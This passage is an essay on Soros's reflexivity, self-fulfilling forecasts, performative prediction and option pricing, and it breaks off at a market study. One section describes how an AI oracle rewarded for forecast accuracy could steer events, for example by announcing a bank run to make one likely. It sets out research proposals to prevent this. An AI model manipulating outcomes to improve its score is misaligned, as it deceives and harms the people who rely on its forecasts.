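# Soros's reflexivity and self-fulfilling forecasts about AI races and bubbles

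## Soros's theory, the self-fulfilling prophecy and the main criticisms

The hedge fund manager George Soros uses "reflexivity" to mean a two-way influence between a situation and the beliefs of the people in it. Their beliefs lead them to act, their actions change the situation, and the changed situation changes their beliefs. Soros, who studied under the philosopher Karl Popper in London in the 1950s, first published the theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He applies it mainly to financial markets. In the usual view, a share's price follows the company's fundamentals, such as its future earnings and its ability to repay its debts, but Soros holds that the price can also change them.

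People now make the same argument about AI. They say that investors who believe in AI fund the boom that seems to justify their belief, or that talk of a race between states starts one. These claims vary in strength. A belief may cause something that would not otherwise have happened, speed up something that was coming anyway, or simply be an accurate description. To tell these apart, we need to know how the belief is supposed to affect events.

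### Two principles and two functions

*Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, Soros's 2013 restatement of the theory, starts from two propositions. The principle of fallibility is that people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly. They may know individual facts, but their overall view is biased or inconsistent or both. The principle of reflexivity is that these imperfect views affect the situation, because people act on them.

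People therefore use thinking both to understand the world, which Soros calls the cognitive function, and to change it, which he calls the manipulative function (the "participating function" in 1987). Facts shape beliefs in the first, and beliefs shape facts in the second. Soros's first example is "It is raining," which is true or false whatever anyone thinks, so a speaker can check it against the weather. In his second, "I love you," the listener's response may change the speaker's feelings and make the sentence more or less true, so the facts no longer provide an independent check.

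Soros put the two functions into symbols in 1987, in a pair of equations that Kwong (2009), in *Mathematical analysis of Soros's theory of reflexivity*, reproduces:

y = f(x)

x = φ(y)

Here x is the situation, y is the participants' view of it, f is the cognitive function and φ is the manipulative function. Each function takes the other's output as its input, so neither has an independent variable. Substituting one into the other gives x = φ(f(x)), so the situation depends on itself through what people think of it. Soros interprets this as a sequence in time, in which today's situation shapes today's view, which shapes tomorrow's situation, and so on. He therefore takes the pair of functions to describe a process of change, not an equilibrium.

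The algebra does not establish that much, because a circular relationship can have a stable equilibrium. Kwong, an engineer, treats the equations as a rule to apply repeatedly and looks for fixed points, where acting on a view produces the same situation that gives rise to the view. Whether people settle at such a point depends on how strongly the two functions respond. Disturbances near the fixed point die away if the slope of f times the slope of φ, ignoring signs, is less than one, and grow if it is more than one. For example, a gap of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1 when the product is 0.5, but grows to 12, then 18, then 27 when it is 1.5. Kwong's model can also produce a boom and then a bust, but only if the two functions are badly mismatched over some range.

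Soros answers this, though not mathematically. He says that views influence events without determining them, and that events influence views in the same way, so the same facts may produce a different view tomorrow, and f and φ are not fixed rules. He also accepts that equilibrium can occur, but thinks full agreement between beliefs and facts is a rare extreme. In his usage, negative feedback brings the two closer together and may eventually make them coincide, while positive feedback drives them further apart. The dispute over equilibrium then becomes an empirical one about how strong the feedback is in a given market, and as Kwong points out, Soros has never specified either function.

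### How a share price changes a company's earnings

Suppose a mortgage trust, a company that raises money from shareholders and lends it on property, has 10 shares and $100 to lend. Its book value (assets divided by the number of shares) is $10 a share. It earns 12% a year, or $1.20 a share. Enthusiastic investors bid the shares up to $20, and the trust sells 10 new ones at that price.

| | Shares | Assets | Book value per share | Earnings per share |
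|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | $100 | $10 | $1.20 |
| After selling 10 shares at $20 | 20 | $300 | $15 | $1.80 |
| After then selling 20 shares at $9 | 40 | $480 | $12 | $1.44 |

Earnings per share have risen by half, although the trust still earns 12% on its assets. The whole gain comes from the price the new shareholders paid. An investor who looks only at earnings per share sees a company growing fast, which seems a reason to pay more. If buyers keep paying twice book value, so that the next 20 shares sell at $30, earnings reach $2.70 a share.

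The last row shows the loop running in reverse. After any sale of shares, the new book value per share is the average of the old book value per share and the issue price, weighted by the number of shares. Earnings per share therefore rise when the trust sells above book value and fall when it sells below. The trust doesn't have to sell at $9, but if it stops selling shares, its earnings per share stop growing, and the buyers thought they were paying for that growth.

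In *The Theory of Reflexivity*, a speech to economists, Soros (1994) calls this equity leveraging. He gives two cases that he thinks demonstrate it perfectly: the conglomerate boom of the late 1960s and the boom in real-estate investment trusts in the early 1970s. He says investors in both booms treated growth in earnings per share as if it had nothing to do with the issue of shares. He seems to have noticed this circularity in the trusts at the time. The blog post *soros 1* (2020) quotes a 1970 investment note in which he contrasted the conventional method, predicting a company's earnings, with these trusts, whose earnings would depend on what investors thought of them.

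Conglomerates raised their earnings per share by buying other companies. A conglomerate with 100 shares, each earning $1 and trading at $30, might issue 20 more to buy a $600 business that earns $50. Total earnings rise from $100 to $150, spread over 120 shares, so earnings per share rise to $1.25 even though neither business has improved. This works only while the conglomerate's shares are expensive. In *Financial Markets*, a lecture in Budapest, Soros (2009) recalls the president of one conglomerate, Ogden Corporation, telling him, "I have no audience to play to."

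### The boom-bust model

Soros generalises from these cases that every bubble consists of a real trend and a misconception about it, and starts when the two reinforce each other. *The World on a String* (Skidelsky 2001) describes a sequence of eight stages modelled on the conglomerates, and the chart in Soros's 2013 paper still has eight segments.

At first earnings improve and hardly anyone notices. During the acceleration, investors notice and buy, which strengthens the trend. At some point earnings or expectations falter, which tests investors' belief, and the boom may well end there. If it survives, investors become more confident, and during the next stage, conviction, a setback in earnings no longer shakes them. Expectations then rise beyond anything the companies can deliver, until people recognise the gap. Prices need not fall right away. Soros describes a twilight period in which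 participants stay in the market although they no longer believe in the boom, and cites Chuck Prince, the former head of Citigroup, who said that while the music plays "you've got to get up and dance". Finally the trend itself turns down, which removes the last support for prices, and they crash. Pessimism then goes too far as well, earnings stabilise, and prices recover somewhat.

In Soros's theory, an alarm that comes to nothing during the testing stage can leave a bubble bigger than before. Soros thinks a "super-bubble" in credit grew from the 1980s to 2008 on the misconception that markets correct themselves. In his account, each crisis should have discredited that idea, but governments rescued the system and people took the recovery as evidence that markets could look after themselves.

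Busts are faster than booms mostly because of borrowed money. Someone who buys a $100 property with $20 of savings and an $80 loan loses half the savings when the price drops by 10%. The lender may then insist on a sale, which pushes prices down further and puts the next borrower in trouble. A boom needs a steady supply of willing buyers, who take time to persuade, while many sellers in a bust are forced to sell. The effect is especially strong in property because easy credit has raised the value of the collateral banks lend against, and credit is at its peak just when prices reverse.

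### Merton and the self-fulfilling prophecy

Soros acknowledges predecessors, including the sociologist Robert K. Merton and Popper, who wrote of an "Oedipus effect" of predictions on the events they predict. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) begins with a sentence from the sociologist W. I. Thomas, which Merton calls the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." A self-fulfilling prophecy is a special case in which a false account of a situation leads to new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true".

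Merton's example is an invented bank in 1932 that is solvent and has much of its money readily available. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, enough depositors believe the rumour to queue for their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. The people who spread the rumour can point to the ruin as proof that they were right all along. Merton also mentions two nations that each believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about.

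In a footnote he describes the opposite case, a forecast that fails because it changes people's behaviour. He calls this a "suicidal prophecy", though "self-defeating prophecy" is the more common term. For example, if a radio station predicts a traffic jam and drivers so take another road, the jam does not happen.

Merton's prophecy and Soros's boom differ in how the belief ends up. The depositors' belief was false when they adopted it, and their withdrawals made it true. Investors in the mortgage trust believe that its growth will continue, and for a time their money makes it grow, which seems to confirm the belief. But this growth cannot outlast the premium on the shares, and the belief ends up false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes the same distinction: a bank run and an investment bubble both end in financial failure, but the failure fulfils the prophecy in the run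 and refutes it in the bubble. In the bubble, only the belief that the investment pays well fulfils itself, and only temporarily. The boom is not a self-defeating prophecy either, because endless growth was never going to happen whatever investors did, whereas the traffic jam would have happened if nobody had listened to the radio.

Biggs also says that to show a prophecy fulfilled itself, one has to show that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. That is hard to do from the outside, because banks also fail when they are insolvent, and a correct forecast of such a failure looks just like a self-fulfilling one. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the causal order and think their belief merely followed the facts. Soros's theory has no such requirement, and Soros has said that he rushes in to buy when he sees a bubble forming.

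### Is the idea obvious and old?

Critics have told Soros for decades that he is stating the obvious. In *Reheated wizardry* (Times Higher Education, 1998), a review of a later Soros book, the economist Paul Ormerod agreed that people's decisions affect one another but faulted Soros for writing as though he had discovered this himself, when Alfred Marshall and other great economists had known it long before. Soros agrees that reflexivity is common sense but replies that economists have ignored it, and that this deserves attention. He also complains that people reduce his theory to the trite remark that psychology influences markets, when he is claiming that investors' bias can alter the fundamentals themselves.

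The philosopher Francesco Guala makes a stronger criticism in *Reflexivity and equilibria* (2013), part of a *Journal of Economic Methodology* symposium on Soros's ideas. He argues that standard economics already has the tools to analyse reflexivity. One is the model with multiple equilibria, in which it is sensible to leave money in the bank if everyone else does, but also sensible to withdraw it if everyone else withdraws. Another is the informational cascade, in which people copy earlier choices because they take them as evidence. Guala thinks the real problem is that economists and investors sometimes lack the information to say where the equilibria and tipping points are.

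This seems right about the feedback loops, and it weakens Soros's call for a revolution in economics, but it less clearly answers his point about fallibility. In the same symposium, Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, argue that existing models leave out fallibility of the kind the economist Frank Knight described, where people do not even know the probabilities. They propose to improve formal theory by building this fallibility into mathematical models, rather than give up on it. Soros's most distinctive contribution is probably narrower than he would like. It is an account of particular channels, above all share issues and credit, through which mispricing an asset changes the asset itself.

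### Would an efficient market correct the error?

Soros describes the efficient market hypothesis as the claim that prices accurately reflect all available information and that departures from equilibrium are random. Under this hypothesis, an informed investor would notice that the mortgage trust still earns 12%, sell the overpriced shares, and bring the price down before any loop could start.

The $20 price may not be too high. If investors accept a return of 6% a year, $1.20 a year for ever is worth exactly $20, and the $1.80 a year after the share issue is worth $30. On those assumptions investors have priced the trust correctly, and the premium reflects only that it can lend at 12% when its shareholders would accept 6%. The worked example therefore proves that a price can change the fundamentals, but not that the price was wrong. To get a bubble, Soros needs buyers who also pay for growth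 that only further share issues at a premium could supply.

Soros gives two replies to the argument about informed sellers. First, they have no fixed value to push the price back towards, since the high price has itself lifted book value from $10 to $15. Second, an informed investor who expects a bubble to grow can make more by buying than by selling, which makes the error larger. Soros has done this himself and insists that it is not irrational. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, sides with Soros here and argues that the hypothesis depends on untenable claims about randomness and economic agents. Shaikh (2013), in *On the role of reflexivity in economic analysis*, likewise contrasts Soros's theory with rational expectations, the assumption that everyone's views converge on a single correct forecast.

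Ormerod's objection is the better one, and I think it is the natural way to read most market history. Prices move constantly but almost never explode, so reflexivity cannot make markets unstable in general.

Soros had conceded much of this four years earlier, in the 1994 speech, where he said that reflexivity matters because it occurs only intermittently. He says elsewhere that most of the time negative feedback corrects the errors, and prices slosh about like waves in a swimming pool. He and the defenders of efficient markets therefore disagree about the exceptions to this pattern.

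### Can any evidence refute the theory?

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Soros's boom-bust model does badly by this standard. Soros says that the length and strength of each stage are unpredictable, that negative feedback can stop a boom at any time, and that nobody can tell from the model whether a test will succeed. A crash can therefore be read as the reversal and a recovery as a successful test. For example, Soros expected the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 to end the super-bubble, and when it did not, he counted the rescue among the things that had made the bubble grow. Ormerod complained at the time that Soros gave no date for his "final crisis".

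Soros admits the difficulty, though not quite consistently. In the 2009 lecture he says that neither his theory nor the efficient market hypothesis is falsifiable by Popper's standards, but a little later he says that events have conclusively disproved the hypothesis. In 2013 he calls both pseudo-scientific by the same standards, and says that this is why he put the word "alchemy" in the title of his first book.

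Soros argues that his interpretation still explains and predicts better. He treats each investment as a conjecture, compares it with the market price, and takes a loss if he is wrong. He offers his own record as evidence, which was good in public markets and poor in private equity, where he could not easily sell. This evidence is weak. Skidelsky supposes that Soros, like other tycoons, acted on instinct, hunch and inside information, and differed from them in his capacity to reflect on his success. Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013) add in *Reflections on Soros* that a refutation rarely shows which assumption was wrong. A losing trade may mean that the theory is wrong, that Soros misread the company, or that he was too early.

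Parts of the theory can still be tested, although its general sequence of stages cannot be refuted. Researchers can check whether a company sold shares above book value, whether its earnings per share rose as a result, and whether they stopped rising when the premium disappeared.

Soros also defends his theory on more philosophical grounds, arguing that Popper's standard does not suit the study of people. In *The Soros Lectures* (2010), he points out that Heisenberg's discovery of the uncertainty principle did not change how particles behave, whereas Marxism, or the theory of reflexivity itself, can change the society it describes. He therefore wanted social science to have its own methods and standards. Several contributors to the 2013 symposium rejected this. Cross and colleagues found no clear line between economics and physics in Soros's account. Notturno (2013), in *Soros and Popper*,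 argued that reflexivity may not be exclusive to social science and may need no special method. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, argued that natural and artificial systems can also be reflexive under specific conditions.

Beinhocker's paper persuaded Soros that he had drawn the line between natural and social science too sharply, as he says in a postscript to his 2013 paper. He had already conceded part of this in 1994, when he told the economists that it was an exaggeration to call the methods of natural science totally inapplicable to society. He still wants separate standards for the two in the near term, to break the hold of rational choice theory on economics, but he thinks they could do more harm than good in the long run, and would now prefer to widen the definition of scientific method beyond Popper's model.

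## Can a published forecast be correct? Proofs and a laboratory test

Popper called any influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", whether the prediction helps to cause the event or to prevent it. In the Greek legend, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. The father abandons him as a baby to prevent this, so Oedipus grows up without knowing him and later kills him in a quarrel. In one of Popper's examples, a forecaster announces that shares will rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believe this sell on the third day, so prices fall early and the forecast is wrong.

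The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that people's reactions to forecasts ruin economic forecasting. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his argument, any forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. But this change need not make the forecast wrong, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for their reaction before publishing.

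### The fixed-point proof

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. The reaction function R gives the actual outcome, R(P), when a forecaster publishes P. The public forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which means that P is a fixed point of R. Grunberg and Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying elections the same year, proved that a fixed point exists if the outcome has a bounded range and R is continuous (has no jumps).

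Suppose the forecast is a single number, such as a vote share from 0 to 1, and let R(P) be the result when forecast P is published. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so R(P) − P is zero or positive at P = 0 and zero or negative at P = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some P from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

Suppose a private poll puts a candidate on 55%, and some of her supporters stay at home when they think she is safe. The result after a published forecast P is

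R(P) = 0.55 − 0.4(P − 0.5)

A forecast of 50% leaves the candidate's result at 55%, and each point the forecast rises above 50% lowers her result by 0.4 points. If the pollster publishes 55%, she gets 53%, and the forecast is wrong. A published forecast P is correct only if it equals the result it produces, R(P). Setting R(P) equal to P gives 1.4P = 0.75, so the correct forecast is about 53.6%.

A pollster who can't do this calculation might publish each result as the next forecast. The table shows what happens with this reaction and with a stronger one, in which each additional point in the forecast lowers the result by 1.5 points.

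| | Reaction of 0.4 | Reaction of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Second forecast | 53.0% | 47.5% |
| Third forecast | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| Fourth forecast | 53.5% | 41.9% |
| Fifth forecast | 53.6% | 67.2% |
| Correct forecast | 53.6% | 52.0% |

With the weaker reaction, each error is 0.4 times the last, and the forecasts settle. With the stronger reaction, each error is 1.5 times the last, so the errors grow. A correct forecast of 52% exists, but the pollster moves away from it and ends up alternating between 100% and 0%. The threshold between the two cases is a factor of one, as in Kwong's analysis of Soros's two equations.

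Voters may also like to back a winner. If each forecast point above 50% instead adds 0.4 points to the candidate's vote, the correct public forecast is 58.3%. Someone who sees the result match the forecast will think the pollster merely described the electorate, but publishing the forecast added 3.3 points.

### Where the proof stops helping

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. If voters are half as responsive as the pollster assumed, publishing a forecast of 53.6% produces a result of 54.3%.

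How much this matters depends on how people act on their expectations. Palacio-Vera models "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, the forecaster can make a forecast come true by publishing it, even if it would have been wrong had it stayed private.

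There may also be several correct forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts would be correct for the same bank on the same day. The 60% forecast is unstable, however. If the newspaper publishes 70%, the probability becomes 71.8%, and repeated updates raise it to 90%. If it publishes 50%, the probability becomes 47.6%, and repeated updates lower it to 10%. In this version of Merton's bank, with the reactions written out, the forecast does determine the outcome.

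If the reaction function has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the radio forecasts a jam and crowd onto it when the forecast is for clear traffic. Either forecast would then be wrong. Forecasting a probability instead doesn't always solve this, because people often change what they do when the probability crosses a threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cut-off.

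Perdomo gives an example in which an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can be correct, but a forecaster can toss a coin and publish either 50% or a tiny bit more. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% after the second, so the forecasts match the outcomes on average. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who randomises in this way can always get close to calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The reaction function may have any number of jumps, and the forecaster doesn't need to know it beforehand, because an algorithm can efficiently learn the forecasts from past reactions.

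This is a much better answer to Morgenstern than the one from 1954. But it requires many similar cases to learn from, such as students or loan applicants, and there is only one race to build advanced AI.

### Rational expectations and Soros's reply

Economists later built the fixed point into their models. In 1961 John Muth introduced rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match, on average, what the model predicts will happen when people hold those forecasts. For example, farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, so a forecast of a very high price would cause a glut that made the forecast wrong. The rational expectation is the price that results when farmers expect that price and plant accordingly.

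An economist can therefore say that the theory already covers reflexivity. Expectations affect prices, prices affect expectations, and the model solves for both together. Guala argued against Soros that economists also have models with several solutions, such as those of bank runs. People have a reason to move towards a solution, since those who keep making the same mistake lose money.

Soros replies that markets need not reach the fixed point. To form the correct expectation, each participant would have to know what the others expect, while the others are trying to work out the same thing. If people also change how they react as they learn, the fixed point moves while they are looking for it.

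The election table supports both sides. Correcting the last error is a sensible way to learn, but it leads the pollster to the fixed point when reactions are weak and away from it when they are strong. A pollster would probably notice swings that widen so regularly and stop copying the last result. But then the argument depends on how people learn, which the existence proof doesn't cover. Palacio-Vera cites Rothschild's 1964 work on farm prices, in which imperfect public forecasts keep the market from ever reaching equilibrium. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a correct forecast may not even exist in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless forecasts are based on only a very narrow class of data.

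Soros is right that rational expectations assumes markets reach equilibrium when it needs to explain how they get there. But his own theory doesn't predict when they will fail to reach it, while the models at least identify what to measure, which is how strongly people react to forecasts.

### Models that change their own data

The same problem arises in practical uses of machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) founded the study of predictive models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. For example, if a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model on recent loans, it uses data that the old model helped to produce.

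Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once people use it, and Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for the average error of a model θ′ on those data. Two definitions then come apart:

- θ is *stable* if no θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ)).
- θ is *optimal* if no θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ′)).

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when every model is tested on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces give no reason to change it, even if a different model would do better.

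Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2(P − 0.5), where P is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, since it produces a 75% chance of heads, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% produces a chance of only 76.7%, so it is wrong by almost seven points. Yet its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The gap is much bigger in Perdomo's example with the jump, where the calibrated forecaster has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible there, while one who forecasts 0% or 100% has an error of 0.01.

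Perdomo and colleagues also proved when retraining leads to a stable model. It does so if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings, and β how strongly a change in the data changes the direction in which training pushes the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error on a single number, γ/β equals 1, so the election condition comes back: the reaction must be weaker than one for one. When ε is larger, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so that retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end.

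In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) handles strong reactions by adding a penalty of size δ on large forecasts during training. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is a fixed signal, such as the quality of a video, plus β times the current forecast, where β is the strength of the reaction (−0.4 in the election example). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the reaction is.

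The penalty can make the forecasts converge to a wrong number. In the election with a reaction of 1.5, a penalty of δ = 1 makes them converge to 37.1%, but publishing that forecast would give the candidate 74.3%. A forecaster who knows β and δ can convert 37.1% into the correct 52%, and Hardt shows how to calculate β from three successive forecasts. In the table's left column, the forecast falls by 2 points and then rises by 0.8, so β is 0.8 divided by −2, or −0.4. The pollster could have stopped copying after the third forecast and calculated the right answer.

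This largely answers the complaint that nobody knows the reaction function, as long as the function is linear and stays the same. If it drifts, as Soros thinks market reactions do, the ratio of successive changes no longer identifies β.

### AI oracles and the reward for accuracy

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building an "oracle", an AI that answers questions or makes forecasts but takes no other action. Developers would train it to forecast accurately by rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This guarantee holds only if the forecaster cannot influence the event, a condition that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules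 for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

Suppose a published forecast can be correct, and that an event would have a 50% chance of happening if the forecast were 50% and a 95% chance if it were 95%. The expected Brier loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. A system that chooses its forecast to minimise this loss will publish 95%, whether the event is a good harvest or a war. Either forecast would be honest, but if the event is a war, the system does harm by choosing the one that makes it more likely.

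The bank run example shows that such a system may not be honest either. A correct forecast of 10% has an expected loss of 0.09, and so does a correct forecast of 90%. If the system instead announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected loss drops to 0.054, the lowest available. The system therefore scores best with a forecast that overstates the probability of a run and will probably ruin the bank.

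Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule does not generally fix this. For every strictly proper rule, there is a reaction function with exactly one fixed point for which a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reaction functions vary, they also show that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range. With two possible outcomes, a rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty. But the stakes then vary enormously between probabilities, so an error near two-thirds might cost a human expert millions of dollars and a similar error near one-half only cents. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can achieve this for all reaction functions of a given strength. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier constructed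 rules that remove the incentive in a narrower two-outcome model with audits.

One alternative is a counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rorke discussed in 2017. The operators hide some of its answers at random and score only those, so it gains nothing from influencing readers. However, it forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In the election it would answer 55%, but if a newspaper printed this, the candidate would get 53%.

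*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes another option, which is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. Once the action is given, the forecast has no other way to affect the outcome. The paper also proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. If a more predictable world helps both equally, neither gains by steering towards it.

Developers can also change what the training optimises. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, and their later paper with Oesterheld consider training that treats the outcome as given while adjusting the forecast. The system then has no incentive to steer the outcome, and under suitable conditions it settles at a fixed point. The starting point of training determines which one, so the system could still settle on the bank run, though not because the run would earn it a better score.

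These proofs are about idealised forecasters that know how people will react and search for the best-scoring forecast. They don't show that existing AI systems do this. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities. A gap that large would matter if a real system behaved this way.

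### An experiment with an AI that made no predictions

All of this assumes that people react to forecasts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people react to an AI's forecasts of their own choices. Participants faced a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. The researchers programmed the predictions instead of having an AI make them.

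In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled the box. In a second study, with 601 people, the difference was larger, 42–45% against about 15%. So just mentioning an AI prediction changed some people's choices and cost them money. In hypothetical scenarios, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect.

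Their fourth study, with 201 people, tested for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Participants made the choice five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. The AI always predicted that people in one group would take only Box B and that people in the other would take both boxes. In the group predicted to take both, the share taking only Box B fell steadily towards the prediction, to 30.6% in the last round. The other group showed no significant trend. Across the two groups, the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed.

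Naito and Shirado say this pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. When the AI always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, and anyone who took only Box B got nothing that round. People may have switched because they were tired of getting $0. In the other group, people who took only Box B received $3 each time and had less reason to change. The prediction determined whether Box B held money, so it did affect behaviour through the payoffs, but that is different from people conforming to what an AI expects of them. The study did not include a group that found Box B empty for five rounds with no AI prediction, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

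## Evidence from markets: option pricing and the AI investment boom

Option pricing is the best-documented case of a theory changing a market. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price up to a given date, and a put option gives the right to sell. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (son of the sociologist) published a theory of what options should cost. The first modern options market, the Chicago Board Options Exchange, opened the same year.

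Sociologists have used this exchange to test their colleague Michel Callon's 1998 claim that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". They call this effect performativity, after the philosopher J. L. Austin's word for statements that do something, such as "I apologise".

### How traders used the Black–Scholes–Merton formula

Suppose a $100 share will be worth either $120 or $90 in a month, and loans carry no interest. An option to buy the share at $100 will then pay $20 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by borrowing $60, adding $6.67, and buying two-thirds of a share. If the share rises, this holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after the loan is repaid. If it falls, the holding is worth $60, which leaves nothing. The option should therefore cost $6.67. If someone offers $8 for it, the trader can sell the option, buy the holding,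 and keep $1.33 whether the share rises or falls.

The Black–Scholes–Merton model extends this argument to a share whose price moves continuously. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argue that its formula succeeded by helping to change the market rather than by discovering a pattern that already existed. Black sold traders sheets of calculated prices, which they took onto the trading floor. They sold options priced above the sheets' values and bought those priced below, which moved prices towards the formula's. The market also came closer to the model's assumptions, such as that trading costs nothing. Economists helped the exchange, too, by giving respectability to options trading, which had a bad reputation.

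The formula stopped fitting option prices after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%. The formula needs an estimate of volatility, meaning how much the share price will move. Traders can't observe this directly, but they can work backwards from an option's price to the volatility it implies. According to the model, all options on the same asset over the same period should imply the same volatility. Since 1987, options that pay out in a crash have implied higher volatility than other options. Higher volatility can make these options much more expensive. With no interest, the right to sell a $100 share for $80 in three months' time costs about 4 cents if volatility is 20% a year, and about 40 cents if it is 30%.

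In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) distinguishes "Barnesian performativity", named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, in which using a model makes the market more like the model, from "counterperformativity", in which using it makes the market less like the model. These resemble self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies, but MacKenzie points out that a model built into software or trading routines can have effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it.

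The 1987 crash may be a case of counterperformativity. Large investors had used option theory to design "portfolio insurance", which protected their holdings by selling as prices fell. The theory assumes that such sales don't affect the price. But when many investors sell at once, their sales push the price down, and the strategy can worsen the crash it was meant to protect against.

### Was the formula simply right?

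The $6.67 follows from arithmetic, so traders looking for riskless profits might have moved prices towards it even if nobody had published a formula. MacKenzie partly agrees. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake that doubled every price, buyers would have kept losing money and other traders would have exploited the error, so the wrong formula could not have lasted. He also warns that an improved fit doesn't prove the formula caused it, because other things changed in those years.

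Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, goes further and argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, because the 1987 crash shows that the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. That seems too strong, since a formula could move prices towards its predictions for a decade and then stop doing so. MacKenzie agrees that the period when the model had this effect has passed.

Other critics doubt that the case generalises. Economists helped to design the US government's auctions of radio spectrum, but *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) finds that this did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way. The philosopher Mäki objects to the word "performative", because saying "I apologise" is an apology, whereas publishing a formula does not price an option until traders act on it.

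The formula probably sped up and standardised a change that competition between traders would have produced in some form. That is a weaker effect than the rumour had on Merton's bank.

### Measuring how much markets react to themselves

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to estimate what share of price moves comes from earlier price moves and not from news. They took 24 million price changes from 1998 to 2010 in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and fitted a model that seismologists use for earthquakes and aftershocks:

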